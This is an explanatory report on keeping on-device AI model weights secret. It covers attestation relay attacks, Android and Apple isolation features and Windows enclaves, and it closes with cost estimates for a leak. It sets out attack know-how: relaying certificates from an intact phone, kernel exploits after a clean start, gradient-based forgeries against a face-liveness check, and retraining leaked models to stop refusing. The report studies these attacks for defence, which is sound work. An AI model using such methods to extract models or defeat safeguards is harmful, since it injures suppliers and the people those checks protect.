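An attestation certificate doesn't show which phone is presenting it. In August 2026, *Bypassing Android Hardware Attestation from the Analyst's Chair* (Le Guevel, published by the security firm Quarkslab) demonstrated this with two phones. The server sent a challenge to an app on a rooted phone. A second, intact phone produced a certificate for the same challenge, and the rooted phone presented it as its own. Every signature was genuine, and the demonstration server accepted the certificate.

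This relay defeats a gated download, because the server sends the model to the rooted phone. With an isolated key, the rooted phone receives an encrypted file that only the intact phone's isolated environment can open, because the private key never left the intact phone.

The demonstration worked because the server didn't check which app had requested the key, although the certificate names it. A different app had made the request on the intact phone. When Le Guevel added a check for the right app, the server rejected the relay. Aldoseri and colleagues had found a similar weakness in version 2 of Samsung's Knox attestation, whose statements didn't name the app. The researchers couldn't get the licence they needed to build a working attack, but Samsung accepted the problem in theory and said that version 3 had fixed it.

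Checking the app's name is worthwhile and takes little effort, but Android, rather than the secure hardware, fills in that name. An attacker who has exploited the kernel of a locked phone could therefore supply a false name alongside an accurate boot state. The server could also ask the phone to sign something new with the attested key. This would make the relay slower and more fragile but would not stop it, because, as Le Guevel notes, the attacker could pass the request to the intact phone too.

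Guardsquare has seen relays in real use. Some let many phones share one leaked key without revealing it, which makes the key harder for Google to find and revoke. A supplier can look for side effects, such as a key from one manufacturer's phone appearing on another manufacturer's device.

| Problem | Gated download | Isolated key |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel exploit after a clean start | Defeated | Holds |
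| Leaked attestation key | Defeated until revoked | Also defeated, if the server accepts that key for isolated environments |
| Start-up flaw that hides an unlocked bootloader | Defeated | Depends on whether the flaw reaches the isolated environment |
| Server accepts a software key as a hardware key | Defeated | Defeated |
| Relay from an intact phone | Defeated if the server doesn't check the app | Holds |

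### Why common root-hiding tools still fail

Attestation did well in a practical test despite these weaknesses. For SANS Institute's *Can Root Detection Be Trusted?* (March 2026), a researcher built a test app and tried to hide root from it in seven scenarios on a Google Pixel 8a running Android 16.

The simplest check, which looked for files and apps that rooting normally leaves behind, missed root in two of the seven scenarios because the tools had renamed or hidden them. A more active check, which looked for tampering in the app's memory, detected root in all seven. Play Integrity's device verdict also detected root in every scenario, despite two tools designed to make the phone look like an approved one. The phone still received the basic verdict each time, which Google's rules allow for a rooted phone.

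These results are compatible with the successful attacks. The tools changed what Android reported about the phone, but the device verdict relied on a boot state recorded beneath Android. A leaked key or a relay gets around that record by supplying a certificate from elsewhere. A kernel exploit leaves the record of a clean start accurate, because the exploit runs after startup. The SANS Institute's published findings include none of these three methods.

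The test therefore shows that hardware-backed checks can stop people who use ordinary root-hiding tools on a recent phone, although it covered only one phone and one app. The active check's perfect score is weaker evidence, because the check ran under the kernel and a more capable attacker could have interfered with it. Still, the researcher, who had limited experience of writing native Android apps, built all three layers within hours using AI coding tools, and Play Integrity is free for up to 10,000 requests a day. A supplier could reasonably use these checks to discourage casual copying.

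### Owners with a lawful reason to change the system

Stricter checks also exclude people who aren't trying to steal anything. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android for Pixel phones, fails Play Integrity's device verdict because it isn't a certified manufacturer's system, even if the user locks the bootloader again after installing it. The GrapheneOS project argues that its system strengthens Android's security, and that apps which refuse it are enforcing Google's business interests, because GrapheneOS doesn't license Google's package of apps and services.

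GrapheneOS proposes that developers use key attestation directly instead of Play Integrity. Phones running GrapheneOS report a self-signed boot state, and the attestation certificate includes the fingerprint of the key that verified the operating system. GrapheneOS publishes the correct fingerprints for 21 Pixel models, so a server can accept those and reject other self-signed systems. The server can't accept every self-signed system, because a phone's owner could also sign one written to extract models.

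GrapheneOS stands to gain from this argument, but the remedy is technically sound. A supplier already trusts many manufacturers to build their versions of Android correctly, and could assess GrapheneOS in the same way. The supplier would have to keep the list of accepted systems up to date and decide which others to include. The list would still exclude people who build their own version of Android.

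GrapheneOS also suggests pinning, where a server stores a phone's key and checks for the same key next time. This protects an existing customer from an impostor with a leaked key, but it helps a model supplier much less, because a thief can sign up as a new customer and needs to pass the check only once.

Isolation could reduce the conflict. With a design like TZ-LLM, a supplier could in principle send a model to an unlocked phone whose secure world was still intact. A supplier that relies on pKVM has a better reason to refuse. A supplier that uses a gated download has to trust the whole operating system, so it has the strongest reason to exclude anyone who changes it.

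### How to find out what suppliers can rely on

Google already has some of the missing evidence. It could publish how many attestation keys it revokes each year, how long attackers use them before revocation, and how many of the revoked keys were remotely provisioned. These figures would show how much safer the new root is than the old one.

The public contest proposed for isolated hardware could answer the remaining questions if it also tested delivery. The organizers would offer one decoy model through a gated download and another through an isolated key. Teams would request both from phones known to be intact, unlocked, running GrapheneOS, or exploited after a clean start. They could also try relays and any leaked keys they found. The organizers would count the rooted phones the server accepted and the intact ones it refused, but would judge each protocol mainly by whether anyone obtained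 the weights.

The gated download should fail to protect the weights on the exploited phones, since attestation can't detect those phones. The main uncertainty is whether the isolated key would stay secret through a year of extraction attempts on phones that use the new root. Until somebody runs such a contest, a supplier has good reason to use attestation for delivering keys to isolated environments, but no good reason to treat a passed check as proof that an ordinary app can keep the weights secret.

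## Which protections consumer devices offer to developers today

A supplier can send a key to an isolated environment only if its customers' devices have such an environment and let outside developers use it. Most phones have suitable hardware, but the manufacturer or the maker of the operating system reserves it for approved software. An ordinary app developer can keep a key in the secure hardware of an Android phone or iPhone, but can't normally run a whole model in that hardware.

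### Who can put code in Android's secure world

App developers can't install programs in TrustZone's secure world. The set of programs there is fixed, and the device's manufacturer typically chooses them (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android*, 2026). A company with a model for reading unusual medical scans would have to persuade each manufacturer to include its program in the phone's firmware.

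Manufacturers have good reason to refuse to let developers add programs to TrustZone's secure side. The Android Open Source Project's *Why AVF?* explains that TrustZone divides software only into secure and nonsecure. Each program added to the secure side gives attackers another possible way in, and a flaw there is likely to compromise the entire device. TrustZone also suits jobs whose memory needs are known in advance, which rules out a language model that loads when a user asks a question.

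Film services can use the TEE without installing their own programs in it. According to Google's security paper, only the TEE can use the device keys that decrypt protected films, and Android gives apps a common framework for managing such content. The paper's list of the TEE's functions includes no similar service for AI models.

Developers are left with the hardware key store and Samsung's model encryption. The key store protects a key but not the decrypted weights, and Samsung's encryption relies on a system service that runs under Android's kernel.

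### Protected virtual machines are for system apps

Android 13 introduced the Android Virtualization Framework (AVF), which creates and manages protected virtual machines. *Android Virtualization Framework*, a 2022 slide deck from the Linux Plumbers Conference, lists machine learning and the protection of intellectual property among the framework's uses and describes TrustZone as "too privileged and fragmented to use".

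The Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) already has much of what a model supplier needs. Google describes a two-step attestation in which a special virtual machine first proves to a trusted server that it is genuine, then checks the software in a second virtual machine and issues that machine a certificate. A supplier's server can verify the certificate, which is the evidence that the isolated-key protocol requires.

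A component called Secretkeeper prevents attackers from reading a virtual machine's secrets by starting an older, flawed version of its software. It releases the secrets only to the original virtual machine or an authorized upgrade. Many phones lack this protection for the trusted apps in their secure world. Kuhne and colleagues still describe AVF's version of this protection as experimental.

Outside developers can't use protected virtual machines directly. According to the Android Open Source Project, only apps signed with the platform key can request permission to create a protected virtual machine or communicate with one. The manufacturer uses that key to sign its own system apps. The phone also won't start a virtual machine unless Google or the manufacturer has signed its software, so an app can't supply its own kernel.

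The platform-key rule restricts honest developers more than attackers. Android enforces it, and the documentation lists it among the rules that fail if somebody compromises Android. An attacker who controls the kernel could therefore start a protected virtual machine that the medical company isn't allowed to create. The attacker still couldn't use this to read another virtual machine's memory, because the hypervisor keeps their memory separate.

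Opening AVF to apps from app stores would therefore require a policy change, but probably not new processors. Google would have to decide how much memory an app could claim and who would check its code. An 8 GB model would be much larger than the usual workload of a protected virtual machine. *A Linux VM on Android via AVF* (Cha, 2025) says these machines normally do small, strictly controlled jobs, such as handling fingerprints, keys and film rights.

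A developer who got permission would still have to run the model on the main processor unless phone makers adopted a change like ASGARD's, which gives a virtual machine temporary use of the phone's accelerator (NPU).

### Which phones have them

AVF runs only on 64-bit Arm devices, and its Java programming interface is optional, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*. Support became much more common after Google required it in new chips. Slashdot's *Android 15's Virtual Machine Mandate is Aimed at Improving Security*, which summarizes a report by Android Authority, says that all new mobile chipsets launching with Android 15 must support AVF, including Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and MediaTek's Dimensity 9400.

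The rule applies to new chipsets, so it doesn't cover many older phones and perhaps some newer ones with older chips. A supplier that required AVF would lose customers with those phones even if Google opened AVF to everyone.

Phones with AVF don't all use the same hypervisor. *Gunyah Hypervisor Software* (Heragu, 2024) describes how Qualcomm added AVF support to its own hypervisor, Gunyah. The Android Open Source Project says alternatives to pKVM must provide similar protection. But pKVM's security certificate doesn't cover Gunyah, so a supplier that relies on the certificate has to know which hypervisor each phone runs.

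### What unlocking does to a virtual machine's secrets

A protected virtual machine needs a key that survives a restart. The Android Open Source Project describes how it gets one:

1. When the virtual machine first starts, the phone generates a random number for it and records which software it loaded and which keys verified that software.
2. On later starts, the phone compares the software with this record. It releases the machine's secrets only if the software passes.
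3. The machine derives a stable sealing secret, and uses it to make the keys that encrypt its stored data.

When the owner unlocks the bootloader, the phone wipes the user's data and invalidates the virtual machine's private data. If the medical company's model were stored there, the owner couldn't open it afterward with the old keys. The owner would have to request the model again, and the server could refuse.

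An owner who takes over the kernel with an exploit doesn't trigger the wipe, so the virtual machine's secrets aren't erased and it can still answer questions.

### How Android keeps Gemini Nano

Gemini Nano, Google's language model for phones, runs through AICore, a system service that downloads and updates the model and handles requests from apps. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the service is available on Android 14 and later, though its features vary by device.

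Google's developer documentation describes two main restrictions on AICore. Only certain system packages can connect directly to it, and changing which ones requires a full system update. AICore also has no direct internet access, so it downloads models through a separate, open-source component called Private Compute Services. AICore handles each request separately and doesn't keep the question or the answer.

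These measures mainly protect the user's privacy from other apps. Android enforces them, so they give little protection against someone who controls the kernel. Neither document mentions a TEE, a protected virtual machine or encryption of the stored weights. Google may use protections it hasn't described, but a supplier has no published basis for assuming that AICore hides Gemini Nano from a rooted system.

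AICore keeps both the old and new versions of a model for up to three days after an update, according to Google. This lets the phone return to the old version without downloading gigabytes again. If the files are readable, an attacker can copy both versions during that time.

The software company Luciq reports that Gemini Nano isn't available on rooted devices and that AICore limits how many requests an app can make each day. Google's two documents don't mention either restriction. A daily limit would slow someone trying to train a surrogate model on Gemini Nano's answers, but an attacker who controls the kernel could interfere with either restriction.

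An outside developer can use Gemini Nano but can't use AICore to protect another company's model. Apps reach Gemini Nano through Google's ML Kit, while developers running their own models use LiteRT-LM, according to notes on a conference talk from AI Engineer (2026). LiteRT-LM gives developers more control over deployment, but they must arrange the model's protection themselves.

### What AISeal promises

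On 7 October 2026, Google announced AISeal, an isolated environment for AI features that use personal information. Ang and Jiang describe a shared vault inside a protected virtual machine. The vault can contain a database of the user's information, an AI model and assistants that use both. For example, an assistant could look up and summarize the user's appointments inside the vault and return only the summary to Android.

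Google designed AISeal to keep personal data cryptographically isolated even if an attacker fully compromises the host operating system. Its database can use Google's AppSearch or a phone maker's own software. Support for running AI models in AISeal's vault will come through "future integrations with AICore", so the announcement doesn't mean that Gemini Nano already runs there.

Ang and Jiang describe the vault without promising that it hides a model's weights from the phone's owner. The user's data would be just as safe if the weights were public, so Google could keep its privacy promise without keeping the model secret.

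Running a model in the vault would still make it harder to steal, because the kernel couldn't read the weights in the vault's memory. But if AICore saved the model unencrypted in ordinary storage before loading it into the vault, an owner with root could copy the file. To prevent this, Google would have to encrypt the model with a key that only the vault could use. It would also have to protect the weights when they moved to the accelerator.

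AISeal could be a useful step towards the kind of service film companies already have. For an outside model supplier, the important additions would be permission to load its own encrypted model and a promise that the device's owner cannot read the weights.

### Apple devices

Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor that protects keys and handles fingerprint and face recognition. Developers can create and use keys inside it but can't load their own programs into it, so, as on Android, it protects a key but not a running model.

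Apple uses hardware to protect face recognition on its NPU, the Neural Engine, but doesn't offer app developers this protection for their models. On recent chips, the Secure Enclave uses the main Neural Engine to check faces for Face ID. The hardware resets the Neural Engine when it switches between the Secure Enclave and the main system, so data from the face check doesn't remain there. TZ-LLM and FlexServe had to solve the same problem of sharing an accelerator between trusted and untrusted software.

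Apple has also added exclaves, which separate some of its operating system's own services from the kernel. They could limit what an attacker gains from a kernel exploit, but they don't give developers a place to run a secret model.

Apps can use Apple's own on-device language model through the Foundation Models framework. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that, as far as its researchers could determine, users and apps can't directly access the model's plaintext weights. They have to send requests through the framework, which lets the operating system control how apps use the model.

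That evidence concerns ordinary users and apps, and doesn't establish what someone could read after taking over the kernel of a jailbroken iPhone or a Mac. It also concerns a model that Apple supplies and manages. Developers who ship their own models have to rely on software-only protection such as Core ML encryption.

### Windows PCs

*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* notes that Intel has deprecated SGX on consumer devices. SGX had seemed the obvious choice for PCs because ordinary developers could use it. Some older computers still have it, and Intel still supports it on server processors, but a supplier that required SGX would exclude people with newer PCs.

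*Amulet*'s speed tests on a laptop with SGX therefore don't show that a supplier could deploy the method on the laptops now in shops.

Windows can provide isolation through its own hypervisor instead. A virtualization-based enclave keeps part of an app's code and data in memory that the normal Windows kernel can't read. It resembles a protected virtual machine, but it belongs to an app and doesn't contain a complete operating system. Its protection depends on the hypervisor, so a supplier would have to verify that the PC had started with the right one, especially because PC owners can often change start-up settings.

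A large model would also need a protected route to the graphics card. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has a confidential mode that protects data on the card and encrypts it on the way there. A supplier can't assume a gaming card offers the same protection. If the enclave has to give plaintext weights to an ordinary graphics driver, an attacker who controls Windows can try to copy them from the driver.

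In *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Lahiri (2026) writes that organizations need new ways to verify systems and software before releasing models to them. This advice is much harder to follow for a company selling an app to the public than for a business that can choose its computers and restrict who administers them, because the app has to run on whatever PC the customer owns.

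### Arm's new protection has not reached phones

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) could suit outside developers better than TrustZone. Kuhne and colleagues explain that TrustZone's secure world has a fixed set of programs, whereas software in the normal world can request a new CCA realm while the device is running. A realm could therefore hold the medical company's model without the manufacturer having to add it to the firmware.

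CCA can also give each realm its own memory encryption key. Some Arm processors may already encrypt memory, but Kuhne and colleagues point out that Android and its protected virtual machines have to share one encryption setting, so the encryption doesn't separate them from each other.

Hardware that supports CCA has been slow to arrive. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* found none as of April 2025 and used Arm's simulator. The simulator counted instructions but couldn't accurately measure time, so its overhead figures are only a rough guide to the slowdown on a real phone. In June 2026, Kuhne and colleagues were still using an emulator and an older Arm board because they lacked CCA hardware.

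Phone software is further along. Islet's *Extending Confidential Computing for Android* describes a prototype that lets third-party apps run selected code in a realm and receive an AI model after attestation, but the prototype runs on virtual Android devices.

Even when phones with CCA go on sale, developers may not be able to use it. Google and the manufacturers could reserve realms for system apps, as they do with protected virtual machines. A supplier should therefore wait for a public programming interface and access to the accelerator before planning a product around CCA.

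### What a developer can use

In the table, "hides weights" means that a protection hides the weights from an attacker who controls the main kernel but has no working exploit for the hardware or trusted software.

| Platform | Mechanism | Open to outside developers? | Accelerator included? | Hides weights from a rooted system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Hardware key store | Yes, for keys | No | No, it returns decrypted weights to the app |
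| Android | TrustZone's secure world | No, the manufacturer chooses the programs | Not for app developers' models | Yes, if the whole model stays inside |
| Android | Protected virtual machine | No, only apps with the platform key | Not on existing phones | Yes, if the phone is locked and the whole model stays inside |
| Android | AICore | Only to use Google's model | Yes | No public evidence |
| Android | AISeal | Unclear | Unclear | Not promised in Google's description of the vault |
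| Apple | Secure Enclave | Yes, for keys | Only for Apple's own uses, such as Face ID | Can't hold a developer's model |
| Apple | Exclaves | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Apple | Foundation Models framework | Only to use Apple's model | Yes | No public evidence; RSAC's finding covers ordinary users and apps |
| Apple | Core ML encryption | Yes | Yes | No public evidence |
| PCs | Intel SGX | Only on older consumer processors | No | Yes, apart from side-channel leaks |
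| Windows | Virtualization-based enclave | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| PCs | Confidential mode on a consumer graphics card | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Phones with Arm processors | CCA | Not yet, prototypes only | Not yet | Designed to, but untested on a retail phone |

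## What a leaked on-device model costs

Most developers can't put a model in isolated hardware yet. Before they negotiate with phone makers or move the model to a server, they need to know how much harm a leak would do. A rival could use the model for free, attackers could more easily find inputs that fool it, outsiders could learn about its training data, and the supplier would lose control over the model's safeguards.

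The owner of a rooted phone can already collect as many of the model's answers as they like. The cost of a leak is therefore only the extra harm that the weights make possible:

cost of a leak = harm with the weights − harm with the answers alone

### What a rival saves

A rival who steals a model saves the price of the nearest legal substitute, which may be far less than the supplier spent on training. If a model cost $2 million to train, but anyone could get nearly the same quality by fine-tuning an open model for $100,000, the theft saves the rival about $100,000. The supplier may lose more than that if the rival takes its customers, but the rival could also have competed for them with the substitute.

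A surrogate trained on the model's answers is another substitute for the leaked model, although a less lawful one. In Huckelberry and colleagues' tests, stealing the weights would have given a thief almost no advantage over a surrogate for the everyday image classifier, but a clearly better person detector.

### Inputs that fool the model

The weights show an attacker which way to change each part of an input. Suppose a face-liveness check, which tests whether a camera sees a living person or a forgery, reduces each photo to three numbers and computes

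*score* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + *x*₃

The check accepts any photo that scores above zero. A forged photo with the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 scores −0.2, so the check rejects it. An attacker who knows the weights raises the first and third numbers by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. The score rises to 0.1 and the check accepts the forgery, although the photo has barely changed.

An attacker who has a neural network's weights can compute the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each input number changes the result. Without the weights, an attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time and watching the score. But a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and many apps show only a label, not the score.

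Attackers face another obstacle on phones, where the software that runs models computes answers but not gradients. Huang and colleagues therefore consider it challenging to attack these models through their weights. REOM, a tool that makes phone models trainable again, largely removes this obstacle. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, it converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. Attacks that used the weights then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary attacks without them.

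That gap of 79 percentage points probably overstates how much a leak helps attackers, because they have better methods that don't need the weights. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also describe a 2024 attack that trained substitute models on the answers of ten real apps and succeeded 66.60% of the time on average. Compared with that attack, having the weights raises the success rate by about 22 points. The two studies used different apps, so this comparison is rough.

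Results for face recognition also suggest a smaller gap. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), an attacker with one model's weights made images that fooled that model, with success rates mostly above 90%. The same images generally had high success rates against two other models the attacker knew nothing about. Attackers who could query those two models directly did even better, so the target's own answers were more useful than another model's weights.

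### Recovering the training data

A model trained on medical records or customers' faces can reveal information about those people. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the supplier trained the model on it. Models usually give the right answer a higher probability for examples they were trained on. If a model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.99 for one scan and 0.70 for a similar one, its losses (a standard measure of error, here −ln of the probability) are 0.01 and 0.36. The first scan is more likely to have been in the training data.

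*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that membership inference attacks that use only a model's answers are nearly as effective as those that use its weights, because the best strategy depends mainly on the loss. By contrast, *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that the strongest attacks without weights, which train reference models to imitate the target, do much worse when their assumptions about the target are wrong. It proposes an attack that uses the weights instead.

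An attacker needs the model's confidence to calculate the loss, but popular Android apps often return only a label. On a rooted phone, the attacker can often read the confidence from the app's memory before the app discards it. Running the model in isolated hardware that releases only the label prevents this, so hiding the weights and limiting the output work best together.

Leaked weights can reveal much more when the supplier has fine-tuned a public model. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, then searches a large collection of public text for the documents that best match the change. On a task that sorts news articles by topic, a model trained on documents selected this way was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for one trained on randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark.

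The method produced a similar result with a language model fine-tuned on web documents. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the expert model. The method finds public substitutes for the training data, so it doesn't expose private patient records. But a thief could use them to train a newer model that would still be useful after the stolen one went out of date.

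### Losing control over safeguards

A supplier can train a model to refuse harmful requests and can filter its answers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing, and the supplier can't correct or withdraw that copy. Researchers have paid little attention to this harm in phone models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues sort attacks into six categories, none of which covers it.

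A supplier loses some control over a model as soon as it runs locally, even if nobody extracts the weights. Fleshman and Lucas (2026) point out in *Living off the Local Model* that a model already on a computer has no access key for the supplier to cancel, and that the supplier can't monitor how people use it. The extra harm from a leak also depends on whether the model can do anything dangerous that a freely available one can't, and a small general-purpose model usually can't.

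### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Google has applied this reasoning on a very large scale. Its Chrome browser includes Gemini Nano, the language model that also runs on Android phones. Chen and Iyengar (2025), in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, call Chrome the widest-reaching deployment of Gemini Nano. They say the open-source software that runs the model reaches hundreds of millions of devices across Google's products.

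Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, updated November 2026) describes how Chrome delivers the model. Chrome normally downloads it when a website or feature first asks for it. Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor to choose between a version with about four billion weights and one with about two billion. Every update replaces the whole model. Some features also use small sets of extra weights, which Chrome downloads separately and applies to the main model. Chrome deletes the model if the disk gets too full.

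The main model arrives as an ordinary file. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) describes online rumours that this multi-gigabyte file was a virus or spyware, and quotes Google as saying that it began rolling out a setting to remove the model in February 2026. Google hasn't tried to hide the file's location. In the discussion thread *Checking storage use* (Steiner, 2025), a Google engineer told a developer where to find it.

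Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024) reports that an unofficial copy of the weights of Google's Gemini model, which somebody had extracted from Chrome, was already available in June 2024. Google kept distributing the model and released newer versions.

Fleshman and Lucas found in November 2026 that an installed model also works when copied into another browser profile. They reported this to Google, which marked the report "Won't Fix". Their test shows that Chrome doesn't tie the model to the profile that downloaded it. It doesn't show whether the current file is encrypted, because they ran the model through Chrome and didn't try to read its weights.

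Google's decision is consistent with Chrome's published security policy. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, excludes attackers who can run software with the user's privileges, because no application can defend against them. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* apply this to AI and describe preventing users from seeing a model's weights as "not feasible on the client devices where Chrome runs".

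Google continues to distribute Gemini Nano with Chrome, which is good evidence that it expects to gain more from having the model there than it loses through copying. The model detects scams and gives web developers free AI features, which makes Chrome more useful even if a rival has the weights. A company that earns its money from licensing one model to other firms could lose much more if that model leaked.

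Google does place some value on secrecy. Its *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service*, which cover Gemini Nano on Android, forbid developers to extract the weights or use the service to build competing models. Google also had no practical way to hide a model on most PCs, so it could either ship a model that people could copy or ship none. The model it shipped is small, and Google keeps its most capable models on servers.

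A leak of the next version, Gemini Nano 4, would reveal even less. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes Google's open Gemma 4 models as its foundation. *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (9to5Google, 2026) reports that the fast version builds on Gemma 4 E2B and the full version on E4B. Google offers Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache licence, so a rival can lawfully start from nearly the same model. A leak would reveal only what Google changed, including the performance improvements that Chou and Chang mention.

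### Models whose secrecy matters more

Secrecy matters more when a model is used to keep people out. Someone trying to get past a face-liveness check benefits from knowing how its model works, and an open model that makes different mistakes is no substitute. A leak can also affect many companies at once if they use the same supplier's model, such as the liveness model that Sun and colleagues found in 81 apps.

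The best-known case involves content matching. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare photos that users uploaded to iCloud with known images of child abuse. Its NeuralHash model turned each photo into a short code and was meant to give similar photos the same code. Programmers found the model in system software that Apple had already released and rebuilt it in a standard format. Within about a day, somebody had made a meaningless grey image with the same code as a photo of a dog, and such images could have caused false matches.

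Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second, secret model on its servers would check any matches. That design limits the damage from a leak, because an image that fools the public model also has to fool one the attacker can't study. Apple dropped the plan in 2022, after objections mainly about surveillance, so nobody found out how well the second check would have worked.

Researchers have also used extracted models to attack ordinary apps. Smart App Attack, which both surveys describe, extracts a fine-tuned model from an Android app and identifies the public model behind it. It then builds a similar model and uses it to craft misleading inputs, which fooled 38 of 53 real apps. Huang and colleagues describe another study that attacked models in iPhone apps by working on the Android versions of those apps. Better protection on iPhones doesn't help much if the supplier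 ships a similar model to phones with weaker protection.

Secrecy is less effective for fraud scoring, because an attacker can sometimes evade a model using only its answers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe GenDroid, which alters malicious Android apps until a detector called Drebin accepts them. It succeeded 99.12% of the time with an average of 77 queries, whereas earlier methods needed more than 1,000. Someone trying to disguise a fraudulent payment could use the same approach. A bank might notice 77 odd requests to its server from one account, but it wouldn't see queries run on the attacker's own phone. Hiding the weights on the phone would therefore give less protection than moving the model to a server.

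If a company fine-tunes a public model on thousands of scans that it paid doctors to label, the resulting weights contain most of what it paid for, and a rival can't download a substitute. But the public model helps attackers undo the disguises used in split inference, and Morris and colleagues' work suggests that it can also help them replace the training data.

### Open models and compression

Open models small enough to run on a phone keep improving, which makes a small secret model worth less to a thief. Meanwhile, compression is bringing much larger models onto phones, where they are easier to steal than on a server.

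In July 2026, the start-up PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Constantin (2026), in *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone*, reports that PrismML shrank it from about 54 GB to as little as 3.9 GB by cutting the storage per weight from 16 bits to just over one. Android Authority puts Gemini Nano's installation in Chrome at about the same size, roughly 4 GB. Apple was in early talks with PrismML about the technology.

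Bonsai belongs to both trends because it is a compressed version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A thief who copied it from a phone would save only the work of compressing Qwen. PrismML's compression method may be worth more than the model, but the patents that cover the method would still apply after a leak.

Compression will make a leak more damaging for suppliers whose large models are clearly better than open ones. If Apple compressed one of its private server models to fit on an iPhone, the phone's owner could try to extract a much more valuable model. For other suppliers, compression also improves the open models that run on phones, so a thief gains less by stealing a supplier's model.

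### Where the research has gone

Researchers have concentrated on keeping models secret, even though the most serious harm from a leak may come from inputs that mislead the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works, of which 61 are studies of attacks or defences and the other ten appear to be earlier surveys.

| Subject | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of intellectual property | 4 | 27 |
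| Inputs that fool the model | 6 | 0 |
| Privacy of data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the model or its results | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Stopping or slowing the model | 1 | 0 |

Of the review's 44 defence papers, 27 (61%) concern intellectual property, although its abstract puts the share at half. (The defence papers in the table add up to 43, not 44.) Only five of the 44 are about protecting language models, and the earliest of those is from 2024.

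The zero for misleading inputs is partly a result of how the team searched. They looked for papers that mentioned both on-device AI and terms such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" or "privacy-preserving". This would have missed the many researchers who work on making models harder to fool but don't mention phones. The imbalance still matters to a supplier, because hiding a model's weights doesn't fix its mistakes, and anyone who can query the model may still find them.

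### Two invented apps

A supplier can compare protections by estimating

*expected cost* = *p* × *L* + *C*

where *p* is the chance that the weights leak during the model's useful life, *L* is the extra harm if they do, and *C* is the cost of the protection beyond ordinary encryption.

Consider an app that summarizes notes using a fine-tuned open model and a bank's app that checks face liveness when people open accounts, and assume that both models last two years. With software-only protection, *p* is 66%, taken from the share of protected apps whose models Sun and colleagues' tool exposed. That figure measures how easy extraction was, so it is too high for an app nobody wants to attack and may be too low for a bank. Assume also that isolated hardware is available, lowers *p* to 10% and costs $400,000, including business lost from customers whose phones are too old.

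For the bank, suppose attackers try to open 500 accounts with forged faces, and each success costs $8,000. Using rounded figures from the REOM tests, 10% succeed without the weights and 89% with them. A leak therefore leads to 395 more fraudulent accounts, which cost $3.16 million. The other amounts are guesses:

| Extra harm from a leak | Note summarizer | Face-liveness check |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's free use | $60,000 | $200,000 |
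| Inputs that fool the model | $5,000 | $3,160,000 |
| Training data | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Safeguards | $5,000 | $0 |
| **Total (*L*)** | **$90,000** | **$3,500,000** |
| **Expected cost, software-only** | **$59,400** | **$2,310,000** |
| **Expected cost, isolated hardware** | **$409,000** | **$750,000** |

The summarizer's supplier should stay with software-only protection, and no plausible change to its figures would change that recommendation. Under these assumptions, isolated hardware is worth buying only if a leak would cause more than about $714,000 of extra harm ($400,000 ÷ 0.56).

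The bank's choice depends on how often attackers can succeed without the model's weights. If 67% of forgeries succeed using only the model's answers, as in the attack on ten real apps, a leak adds only 110 fraudulent accounts and *L* falls to $1.22 million. Isolated hardware is still cheaper, at $522,000 against $805,200 without it. But if known flaws in customers' phones raised the chance of a leak to 50%, the hardware option would cost $1.01 million, more than going without it.

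The bank could also keep software-only protection and add a second check on its server, as Apple planned for NeuralHash. Under the original assumptions, if this check costs $150,000 and catches 80% of the forgeries that fool the phone, the expected cost is about $792,000, slightly more than with isolated hardware. But the server would also catch 40 of the 50 forgeries that succeed without the weights, saving another $320,000 and bringing the net cost to about $472,000. Customers would have to let the bank's server process images of their faces.
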